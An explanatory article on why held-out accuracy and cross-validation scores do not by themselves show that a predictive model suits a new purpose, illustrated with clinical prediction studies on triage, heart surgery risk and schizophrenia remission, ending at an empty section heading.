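# Why accuracy on held-out data does not show that a model is fit for a different purpose

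## What a test score says and what a purpose asks

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as a patient's chance of dying, the species in a photograph, or the price a house will fetch. In machine learning, a program fits the rule to training data, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. Because a rule can match those cases by memorizing them, developers set some aside before fitting and use them afterwards as a test set. The share of correct predictions on the test set is the model's held-out accuracy. If developers use another measure, the result is called a held-out score. Many developers repeat the split and average the scores, which is called cross-validation. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

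People usually want a model for something other than its test set. A model's purpose is a stated use, which specifies the cases it will be applied to, who will use it, what they want to decide or learn, and what the consequences of error are. A model is fit for purpose when it is good enough for that use. Philosophers of science also call this "adequacy for purpose". Developers usually offer high held-out accuracy as evidence of fitness, but a model can have either without the other.

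### One risk score, two hospitals

In *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a risk score for emergency department patients at each of three Korean hospitals. Each score adds up points for eight facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and state of consciousness. In the first hospital's version, a systolic blood pressure below 90 adds 9 points and an oxygen saturation below 90 percent adds 17. A higher total means a higher risk of dying within two days. The team fitted each score to 70 percent of that hospital's records from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the other 30 percent.

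The first hospital's score reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.913 on its own test set. AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the second hospital wants to use this score at its triage desk, where a nurse decides who sees a doctor first. Whether 0.913 is a good reason to adopt the score depends on three things the test held fixed: the population, the measure of error and the way the model is used.

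The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and so from the same training domain, meaning the same population, place, period and method of recording. The researchers had excluded minors, trauma patients and people who were dead on arrival, who together made up about 40 percent of the first hospital's visits. The target population, meaning the cases the model will be used on, is everyone who comes to the second hospital's triage desk, including people with injuries. Even without injured patients, the two hospitals' populations differ. Among patients who died within two days, 74 percent had cancer at the first hospital and under 10 percent at the second.

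Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. Only about 0.5 percent of the first hospital's patients died within two days, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone is right about 99.5 percent of the time but doesn't help nurses. That rule would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every patient the same score. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the second hospital plans to send every patient with a predicted risk above 5 percent to a resuscitation room, it also needs the predicted probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies.

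A model's score also depends on the outcome used in the test, since dying within two days is a different event from needing a hospital bed. *Predicting inhospital admission at the emergency department*, a review of 16 models, found 12 tests on independent data, meaning data collected separately from the training data. Performance varied substantially, and the reviewers thought this was probably because some tests used an outcome the model was never intended to predict.

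The way a score is used is the easiest of the three to overlook. Yu and colleagues computed their scores from stored records after the patients' care had ended, so the scores could not affect that care. At a triage desk, nurses see the scores and sometimes overrule them or trust them too much, and some patients wait longer as a result. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found several AUROC values above 0.90 but no prospective or randomized trials, and no direct evidence of fewer deaths or better patient flow. The reviewers took this as a sign that the research is at an early stage, not that the models had failed.

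*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a finer division, describing every test result by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The period can be treated as part of the population, and the object and conditions as part of the way of use. But listing the object separately makes it clear that a model alone and the same model with a professional checking its output are different things to test.

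### The argument

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write out the inference that a held-out score does support. Take a model f and n test cases, where xᵢ holds the facts about a case and yᵢ its recorded outcome. The score is the average error on those cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the discrepancy between prediction and outcome. It serves as an estimate of the expected error,

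R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average over the whole population that supplied the test cases. Three conditions are enough to justify the estimate. The test cases must be independent of the model, so that nobody has used them to fit it; they must be independent draws from one distribution (statisticians write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed); and there must be enough of them. AUROC compares pairs of cases instead of averaging over single ones, but it too estimates a property of the population behind the test set.

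In the formula, the distribution over which E averages represents the population, and ℓ represents the measure. The formula has no symbol for how people use the model's output, f(x).

With this in hand the case against reading fitness off a score takes four premises.

1. A held-out score estimates how a model performs on one population, by one measure, in one way of use.
2. A purpose comes with its own population, measure and way of use, and any of them may differ from those of the test.
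3. Where they differ, the test contains no observation of the model under the purpose's conditions, so the score does not test the step from one to the other.
4. Anyone who infers fitness from the score therefore relies on bridging assumptions, claims that good performance under the test's conditions means good performance under the purpose's, and these need evidence of their own.

It follows that held-out accuracy alone cannot establish fitness for a purpose whose conditions differ from the test's.

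The first premise is ordinary statistics. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, calls evaluation on a fresh i.i.d. test set mathematically sound for the distribution of interest, but points out that freshness is increasingly hard to guarantee when developers train large models on most of the internet. If a test set has leaked into the training data, the score may not show even how accurate the model is on that distribution. In Talwar's opening example, which illustrates the second premise, a model has 99 percent accuracy on a public benchmark, but an evaluator who wants to know whether it suits a real use still has to find out its rates of false positives and false negatives.

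The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and a simple example shows why it holds. If we add a line to the first hospital's score that returns zero for any patient with an injury, its AUROC stays exactly the same, because the test set contains no injured patients. But if the altered score were used for triage, it would send accident victims to the back of the queue. Two models can therefore agree on every test case and still differ greatly in their fitness for triage, and further testing on the same kind of patient won't distinguish them. Reynolds traces this to Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, in which every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also fits a rival hypothesis on which the next one will be blue.

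Nobody would write that extra line on purpose, but a fitted model can come close to it by accident, because relying on something peculiar to the training domain does not lower its score on a test set from that domain. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) states that with i.i.d. test data, every correlation that held in training appears again in the test, which makes the score a reasonable estimate of generalization. For the same reason, the test cannot show which correlations will fail at the second hospital.

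Yu and colleagues found that each score also worked well at the other two hospitals, despite the differences among the patients. AUROC values were between 0.913 and 0.930 when the scores were tested at their original hospitals and between 0.885 and 0.930 when they were tested at the others. The original results were a good guide to performance elsewhere, but the researchers learned this only by running the additional tests. Other teams have had worse results. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, a study of childhood appendicitis, reports lower performance at a second hospital than on the original data. It attributes the drop to a shift in how common appendicitis was among the patients, and possibly to differences in referral practice and documentation.

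Evidence now supports one bridging assumption for the Korean score, that it ranks uninjured adults about as well at a neighboring institution. Several others remain open, and each needs its own evidence. Records of trauma patients would help show whether the score also ranks injured patients. Clinical judgment about urgency would help settle whether ranking by two-day mortality is close enough to what a triage nurse needs. A trial is needed to find out whether nurses who see the score make better decisions than nurses who do not.

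Two good results also do not always imply a third. Reynolds gives a legal example with invented figures. A model answers 90 percent of benchmark questions correctly when the relevant legal materials come with the question, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings can be true while one finished memo in five omits a controlling case, because the benchmark never tested whether the tool finds the law and the lawyers were looking only for fabrications. Similarly, vendors advertised real legal research tools as free of hallucinations based on how the tools worked, but a preregistered evaluation that Reynolds cites later measured hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

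### What "cannot establish" means

A high held-out score is evidence that a model is fit for a purpose, and often strong evidence, but it is not sufficient. A developer who has to choose between a model with an AUROC of 0.91 and one with 0.60 should normally start with the first. A high score is also often necessary, since a model that cannot rank patients from its own hospital is unlikely to rank patients from another. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the measurement implies the inference only when combined with further assumptions. They add that the support is a matter of degree, and that broader conclusions need more assumptions. For instance, justifying a decision rule from a score also requires arguing that the rule reflects what people value, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful effects on the wider system.

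The amount of further evidence needed to show that a model suits a purpose varies widely, and is sometimes very small. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) discuss a model that predicts heart attacks in patients who arrive with chest pain. If a Manchester hospital built the model from its own records and wants it only for its own patients, a careful internal validation, which tests the model on data from the collection used to build it, may be enough. Testing it in other cities would add little. If a London hospital wants to use the same model, a new test is needed. Sperrin and colleagues therefore object to calling any model "valid" or "validated" without saying for whom. They call the difference between the patients in a test and the patients in the intended use a "validation gap", and note that a gap in time always remains because use comes after testing.

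*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly assume a "validated" model is approved for clinical use, when many models that have gone through some form of validation still perform poorly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that validation is never complete, because patients and measurement procedures vary from place to place and change over time. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population the model was intended for. Without that description, nobody can list the assumptions needed to get from the test score to a claim about the intended use.

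### What published evaluations covered

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. In 175, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used test data from a different distribution, so at least 33 papers did both. Only 26 reported error bars of any kind. The survey is small, and Hutchinson and colleagues classified the papers themselves, but even with many classification errors, most of the papers would still have used test data from the training distribution.

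The survey is now old, and practice since then has been uneven. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) found that 71.5 percent of the studies it audited ran at least one test outside the training distribution, and that 35 percent used a random split as a headline test. Only two studies held out a sensor. Some medical reviews are much less encouraging. Of 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 21 tested on data from another place or an independent cohort, and 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test, internal or external.

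Hutchinson and colleagues argue that whether a model is good depends on its use, just as whether a glass is good depends on whether a toddler or one's boss will drink from it. Much research is what they call "learner-centric": it uses a model to judge the learning method that produced it. They consider an i.i.d. test set a sensible way to compare two methods on equal terms. An "application-centric" evaluation instead assesses how the model will behave among the people and systems around it. Problems arise when application developers use the researchers' scores for this second kind of evaluation.

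Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a developer has to make six assumptions to conclude from a test score that a model is fit for a purpose. They illustrate these with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries. Consequentialism, as they use the word, means counting only the model's direct effects, and so disregarding whether blind people had a part in the design. Abstraction from context means considering only the app's inputs, correct labels and predictions, and not whether a human helper is available when the model is unsure. "Input myopia" means ignoring the input once the model has made its prediction, so an evaluator will not notice that the errors fall mostly on uncommon products, and therefore mostly affect cooks with unusual diets.

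The remaining assumptions turn what is left into a single percentage. Quantifiability means that the effects on each person fit on one numerical scale and can sensibly be averaged across people. The equivalence of failures means that every error counts equally, whether the app confuses two pasta shapes or misses a food that could set off a dangerous allergic reaction. The validity of the test data means that the test photographs resemble the ones blind users will take in lighting, focus and framing.

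Five of the six assumptions each concern one of the three conditions. The validity of the test data concerns the population; input myopia, quantifiability and the equivalence of failures concern the measure; and abstraction from context concerns the way of use. Consequentialism fits none of them, because how a model was made is not part of its performance in any setting. Few developers would defend all six assumptions, and Hutchinson and colleagues say they are not attacking anyone so naive. They object that even sophisticated evaluations usually rely on all but one of them. For example, a robustness test with blurred and badly framed photographs would no longer take the validity of the test data for granted, but it could still count the pasta and the allergen as one error each.

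## What cross-validation estimates

When data are scarce, a single test set is expensive, because the model cannot learn from any case that the developer sets aside. Cross-validation uses every case for both jobs. The analyst shuffles the n cases and deals them into K equal groups, called folds. She fits the model K times, leaving out a different fold each time, and scores each fitted model on the fold she left out. The cross-validated error is the average over all n cases,

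Êrr = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the model fitted without the fold that contains case i, and ℓ measures error as before. Five and ten are common choices for K. If K equals n, each fold holds one case and the procedure is called leave-one-out.

For example, suppose six patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4, 1, 5, 8 and 10 days. A simple model predicts the same stay for everyone, which is the average stay in its training data. The error is the number of days between the predicted and actual stay. With three folds, the calculation runs as follows.

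| Stays left out | Stays used for fitting | Prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1, 5, 8, 10 | 6 | 4, 2 |
| 1, 5 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 6 | 5, 1 |
| 8, 10 | 2, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | 5, 7 |

The six errors add up to 24, so the cross-validated error is 4 days. The analyst would normally refit on all six patients, and the refitted model predicts 5 days. Its average error on those same patients is only 2.7 days, but that figure is too optimistic because the average it predicts includes each patient's own value.

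The cross-validation estimate of 4 days is the average error of three models, which predict 6, 6 and 3 days. The hospital will use a fourth model, which predicts 5 days and which nobody has tested.

### The model in hand and the method behind it

The model that predicts 5 days has a definite average error on future patients from the same population. Statisticians write this error as Err_XY because it depends on the training data (X, Y). Fitting the same method to six other patients would have produced a different model with a different error. The average of Err_XY over all training sets of that size is Err, the error of the fitting method. A hospital about to use one model wants to know Err_XY, while a researcher comparing two methods wants to know Err.

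Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, drew this distinction and argued that ordinary K-fold cross-validation mixes the two quantities and so has no clear statistical interpretation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, studied linear models fitted by ordinary least squares and scored by squared error. They proved that if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of Err_XY once the features are fixed.

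The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. This is because adding a linear function of the features to every outcome shifts each prediction by the same amount as its outcome, so the cross-validated error stays the same. It is a classical result that the coefficients and residuals are independent in this model, so the two errors are independent as well.

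Suppose two teams have data sets with identical features but independent noise in the outcomes. The second team's cross-validation score is as informative about the error of the first team's model as the first team's own score. Because the error of a particular model, Err_XY, varies around the method's average error, Err, a good estimate of Err is still a sensible guess for any one model. But the first team can't tell from its score whether its model is better or worse than the method's average.

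How much this matters depends on the spread of Err_XY. With a few features and many cases, the gap between Err and Err_XY is negligible compared with the sampling error of the score. It becomes noticeable when the number of features is a sizable fraction of the number of cases. The proof covers only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the score and Err_XY, and the score was again slightly closer to Err. They obtained the same theoretical result for several alternatives to cross-validation, including a single train-test split if the analyst then refits the model on all the data.

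Err is still the right target for some purposes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) examines how well a training procedure can predict people's lives from survey data, a question that doesn't depend on any particular fitted model. It interprets its standard errors as the variation one would see across repeated versions of the survey.

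An analyst who does care about one particular model can train it on one part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep it without refitting. The resulting score targets the right quantity, but it is noisy when the test part is small. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, reduce the noise by borrowing from other splits of the same data. Let Êrr₀ be the kept model's score on its own test part, with sampling variance σ². Let μ̂ be the average score over many random splits, and τ² the variance of the true errors of the models that those splits produce. Their simpler estimator is a weighted average:

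(Êrr₀/σ² + μ̂/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

A large test part makes σ² small, and the estimate then stays close to the model's own score. If the models hardly differ from one another, τ² is small and the estimate moves toward the average. Pan and colleagues tried this on records of hourly bicycle rentals, training on 80 records, testing on 220, and using about 17,000 more to calculate the true error, which was 17,665 squared rentals. The single split missed it by 2,050 on average and cross-validation by 2,040, while the two versions of the new estimator missed it by 1,925 and 1,940, or about 5 percent less. In other divisions of the data, the new estimators did about as well as the better of the two older ones, which is still useful because an analyst doesn't know beforehand which one that will be. The drawback is that the kept model is never trained on its test cases.

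*Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) uses a single fit to compute an interval for the error of one logistic regression model with many predictors. On samples of 100 and 200 cases from a standard diabetes data set, its intervals were 6 to 10 percent wider than the usual ten-fold cross-validation intervals and took about a fifth of the computing time.

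### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

Analysts often attach a margin of error to a cross-validated score. The usual recipe takes the standard deviation of the n individual errors, divides it by √n, and goes about two of these standard errors either way for a 95 percent interval. Dividing by √n is correct for independent errors, but cross-validation errors are not independent. Two patients in the same fold are scored by the same model, and two patients in different folds each helped to fit the model that scored the other. If a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds, then

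Var(Êrr) = a₁/n + ((n/K − 1)/n) a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) a₃.

The usual formula keeps only the first term and drops the covariances, which are typically positive, so it tends to understate the variance. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, of which only four affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of cross-validation's variance can be computed from a single run, so a better formula applied to the same run cannot fully solve the problem.

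Bates and colleagues therefore run cross-validation inside cross-validation. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the remaining K − 1 folds, and compare the resulting estimate with the average error on the fold they set aside. The squared difference includes both the error of the cross-validation estimate, which they want to measure, and the randomness of a finite fold, which they can calculate and subtract. They average over all folds and many reshuffles to estimate how far cross-validation tends to be from Err_XY, and use the result to set the width of the new interval.

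In their setting with 90 cases, the usual intervals missed Err_XY 28 percent of the time and the nested ones 13 percent. The nested intervals do not always fix the problem completely. On samples of 50 from a data set about crime in American communities, they still missed 14 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the usual ones. Nested cross-validation also needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. That took ten seconds for a small logistic regression, but it rules the method out for a model that takes a day to train. The life-outcomes researchers decided against it partly for this reason, noting that their main claims did not depend on the exact coverage of their intervals.

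The usual intervals can be too narrow on real data as well as in simulations, even though they improve as the number of cases grows relative to the number of features. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) checked over 1,800 real data sets, most of them with far more cases than features. Nominal 95 percent intervals contained the score on a separate half of the data only about 55 percent of the time. Roth calculated the intervals more crudely than usual, from the spread among five fold averages, and replacing the normal distribution with the t distribution raised the coverage to 70 percent. Some of the remaining misses may be due to noise in the comparison score, especially in small data sets. Even so, a margin of error around a cross-validated score is usually best read as a minimum.

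According to earlier work cited by Bates and colleagues, comparing two methods on the same folds is in some respects easier than estimating either method's error. But *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) describes a failure in a common procedure for computing confidence intervals for the difference in error between two methods, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

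### More data and more folds

The score in the hospital example also depends on the shuffle. If the folds had been {2, 10}, {4, 8} and {1, 5}, the cross-validated error would have been 3 days instead of 4. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate this split noise from sampling variance, which comes from having these six patients and not six others. If the analyst repeats K-fold cross-validation with R different shuffles and averages the results, the variance of the average is

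sampling variance + (split noise of one shuffle)/R.

Repeating cross-validation therefore removes only split noise. Leave-one-out cross-validation has no split noise because there is only one way to leave out each patient once. In the example, it gives an estimate of 3.2 days. Sampling variance is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so an analyst needs about four times as many patients to halve the typical sampling error.

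Using more folds in cross-validation mostly reduces bias rather than random error. Whatever the number of folds, K, each case is tested once and has the same total weight in training. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, for this reason, the main part of the variance does not depend on K under fairly general conditions. With five folds, each model trains on only 80 percent of the data and tends to be slightly worse than the final model, so the score is slightly pessimistic. More folds reduce this bias by bringing the training sets closer to full size. They usually reduce the smaller, remaining part of the variance too, contrary to the common warning that leave-one-out is especially variable. AUROC is an exception, because ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs of patients in the same fold, so smaller folds add noise from how the data are split.

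All these results assume that the cases, including future ones, are i.i.d., and cross-validation can't check this. As Keevers points out, pupils at one school share teachers and funding. A random split puts pupils from the same school in both the training and test sets, so the score estimates performance on new pupils at known schools. To estimate performance at new schools, the analyst has to leave out whole schools.

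Let P be the population that supplied the data and Q the population on which people will use the model, and write R_P(f) and R_Q(f) for the error of a fitted model f on each. Then

Êrr − R_Q(f) = [Êrr − R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)].

More data, more folds and more shuffles affect only the first bracket. The second bracket is the difference between the populations, and no amount of data from P is enough to estimate it without an assumption about Q. With ten times as many records from the first Korean hospital and the same exclusions, the researchers would have learned nothing about injured patients.

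### Leakage and reuse of the test data

A score can also misstate how well a model performs on the population its data came from. This happens when information about the test cases gets into the model before the test, which is the most familiar form of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between features and outcome that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. One model it describes predicted high blood pressure from features that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another study used tissue images from the same patients for both training and testing, although its claims were about new patients.

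Their survey found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. These counts do not give a rate, because the list is compiled from reviews that found errors, and the share of affected papers varies widely between those reviews. For example, it was 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions, but 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging. The true number of affected papers is probably higher than the count, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. However, the count also includes papers whose test data did not represent the population their claims were about, and the scores in those papers may be correct for the population that was tested.

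Leakage can reverse a scientific conclusion. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method, at predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan reexamined these papers and found leaks in all of them. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression. Peer review does not reliably catch such mistakes. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had collected over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

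A subtler leak comes from choosing variables before splitting the data. Suppose a researcher has measurements of 10,000 genes from 100 patients, and is studying a disease unrelated to any of them. By chance, some genes will correlate with the disease in these patients. If the researcher picks the best 20 using all the patients and only then starts cross-validation, the chosen genes already match the outcomes in every test fold, and the model appears to work. Repeating the selection inside each training set prevents this. Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan demonstrated the problem with gene data in 2002. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured it on eight small data sets padded with irrelevant variables, and found that selecting before splitting raised AUROC by 0.019 on average. Roth found almost no effect in ordinary data sets, but an average increase of 0.018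 in 49 data sets with many variables relative to cases.

Some leaks matter less. Many analysts rescale variables using averages from the whole data set, which is technically a leak, but both studies found that its effect was close to zero. In Sharma's tests, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 0.015. The harmful leaks in these tests gave the model information about the outcomes of test cases.

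Tuning on the test set inflates the reported score. A developer who tries ten settings and reports the best score is picking the highest of ten noisy numbers, which will be too high on average even if the settings are equally good. Roth isolated this effect by changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUROC by 0.137 with 50 cases and by 0.059 with 2,000, but by only 0.005 in a group of larger data sets with 10,000 cases each. Choosing the best of ten different configurations on the test set added 0.040 on average, but Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, so some of that gain is real. The gain was still 0.039 at 10,000 cases, where luck should add little, which suggests that much of it may be real.

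The standard remedy for tuning is also called nested cross-validation, but it corrects the score, whereas the procedure of Bates and colleagues corrects the width of the interval around it. The developer chooses the settings by cross-validating within each training set, then scores the model with those settings on the outer fold, which was not used to choose them. Sudhir Varma and Richard Simon showed in 2006 why developers need this remedy.

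Neither procedure helps when a whole field tunes on one public test set. Keevers notes that information from such a set gradually leaks into the methods people develop, and that researchers tend to publish a new algorithm only if it beats the old ones. Published scores can therefore be too high even if every team followed the rules.

### Where cross-validation is enough

Despite the title of his report, Keevers calls cross-validation a powerful tool that makes relatively few assumptions. He thinks it works well for structured problems with objective measures of performance, such as chess, checkers and Go. These are closed problems, in which everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the rules do not change between the test and the next game. Developers usually test a Go program by having it play rather than by dividing a data set into folds, so the examples support held-out testing in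 general more than cross-validation in particular. Outside games, Keevers expects cross-validation to work well when the recorded outcomes are close to the truth and prediction is the main aim. Missing data need not be a problem if the gaps occur completely at random.

His objections apply when these conditions fail. If experts disagree about the right answer, as when psychiatrists change the boundary between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, a high score shows only that the model is consistent with one set of labels. A trading strategy may do well on held-out historical prices and still lose money, because the trader's own orders move the price. Cross-validation can also fail to select the correct linear model even with unlimited data, which matters to someone who wants to find the true explanation and not just make good predictions.

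The report is a review of other people's work, and Keevers says he did not compile its list of problems systematically. He also grants that many of them affect p-values, confidence intervals and other statistical checks just as much. He therefore argues against using cross-validation as the only check. He recommends examining where the data came from, using the model only in situations where it has been validated, inviting criticism from people outside the development team, and monitoring performance after deployment.

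## Validation on independent data

Measuring the gap between a model's error on its original population and its error on the population of use requires testing the model on cases from outside the original collection. How much the test can reveal depends on how independent those cases are from the original data.

| Source of the test cases | What may differ from the training data | What usually stays the same |
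|---|---|---|
| New cases, same collection | Chance differences only | Period, site, staff, instruments, definitions |
| Later period, same site | Patients, treatments and recording habits that changed with time | Site, most staff and equipment |
| Another site, same research team | Local population, referral and care | The team's definitions, protocol and data cleaning |
| Another site, other team and instruments | All of these | The model, and sometimes the definition of the outcome |

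Researchers often call a random test set independent because no patient appears in both parts of the data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* rejects that label because both parts come from the same source. In *Prognosis and prognostic research*, Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009) place a test on later patients from the same hospital between internal and external validation. Such a test is independent of the model's development, but the patients and laboratory methods are still much the same.

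In 1999 Amy Justice, Kenneth Covinsky and Jesse Berlin set out a longer scale of validation levels for medical prediction. According to the summary in Medical Algorithms, an online collection of clinical scores, the scale runs from level 0, an internal split of the data at one location, to level 5, which requires tests at several locations, by several groups and over several time intervals.

### Reproducibility and transportability

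Justice and her colleagues also distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. A model is reproducible if it performs well on new samples from the population it was built for, and transportable if it performs well on samples from a different but related population. Cross-validation can estimate reproducibility, but testing transportability requires data from outside the original population.

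Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, point out that a sample from another study may be so similar to the original that testing on it mostly repeats the internal validation. They measure similarity with a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts from a patient's features and outcome which of the two samples the patient came from. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the samples are practically interchangeable.

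Their example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, which they fitted to 1,295 primary care patients and tested on three other samples. The membership model could barely distinguish one of these samples from the original (AUROC 0.56), so that test mainly measured reproducibility. It distinguished the other two better (0.71 and 0.68), and the diagnostic model performed adequately on them too, which is evidence that it was transportable. The sample with 0.71 came from primary care, like the original patients, and the one with 0.68 came from hospital care, so the type of clinic was a poor guide to similarity. A membership model can detect differences only in what both studies recorded.

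In *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model?* (2000), Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston also distinguished statistical from clinical validity. A model is statistically valid if its predictions fit the data and are unbiased in new patients. It is clinically valid if it performs well enough in new patients for what doctors need it to do. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that gives every patient the average risk is unbiased but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between patients. A model that gets every risk wrong by the same factor is biased but may still rank patients well enough to be useful.

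EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery from 17 facts about the patient and the heart. When a team tested it in Australia, the patients were older than the European ones used to build the model, and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Yet in each of three risk groups, only about half as many died as the model predicted. It still ranked patients well, so a surgeon could have used it to decide which patients needed the closest attention, but not to tell a patient her risk. Altman and colleagues note that such a model is easy to recalibrate, although the updated version may need another test.

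### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) compared internal and external tests of predictions about which patients in five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia would meet a standard definition of remission after four weeks. They chose the trials because they were comparable. Janssen funded all five, and each randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, used the same symptom scale and recorded similar information at the start. The patients varied more, with one trial enrolling adults in a first episode, two adults with chronic illness, one older adults and one teenagers. Of 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents, 1,513 had symptom scores both at the start and at week four.

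The team used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. They fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables toward zero. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remitting patients and the share of non-remitting patients that the model classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, however common remission is.

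| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for fitting | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Fitted on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Fitted on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Other definitions of improvement gave the same pattern. Random forests, which can pick up complicated interactions between variables, also gave the same pattern but overfitted the training patients even more.

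The largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, is ordinary overfitting, which cross-validation revealed. Cross-validation did not reveal the further drop to 0.54, which removed more than half of the remaining advantage over chance. The 0.60 may be slightly high, because the team used the same folds to choose among 400 settings and to score the winner. Individual results are noisy because some of the trials were small. The one with older adults, for example, had 99 patients, of whom 24 remitted. The held-out scores were weak to begin with, so the study does not show that an excellent held-out score can collapse elsewhere, though it is sometimes taken to. The "excellent accuracy" in the paper's conclusion can only refer to the scores on the training patients.

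Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. Patients may differ too much between trials, although the models also did badly between the most similar trials. The researchers who ran the trials may not have recorded the facts that matter, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on features of the trial itself, such as its recruiting procedures or treatment protocol.

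A model cannot learn the effect of such a feature from one trial, because the feature has the same value for every patient in it. Suppose a patient's improvement y depends on the severity of symptoms at the start, x, on some feature of the trial, z, and on the two in combination:

y = a + bx + cz + dxz.

In a trial where z equals z₁, this becomes

y = (a + cz₁) + (b + dz₁)x.

A regression on that trial can recover the two numbers in brackets, but it cannot separate a from c or b from d. In another trial, where z equals z₂, the correct numbers are a + cz₂ and b + dz₂, but the model still uses the old ones. Cross-validation within the first trial cannot detect this error, because z equals z₁ in every fold.

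Pooling four trials gives at most four values of z. The trials also differ in many ways besides z, so a regression can easily link an effect to the wrong difference. This may be why pooling did not help, though the study was not designed to test this. Remission ranged from 24 percent among the older adults to 47 percent in the first-episode trial, so the trials did differ in something that mattered. Chekroud and colleagues expect ordinary clinics to vary more than these carefully controlled trials did.

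### Two cohorts where the models carried over

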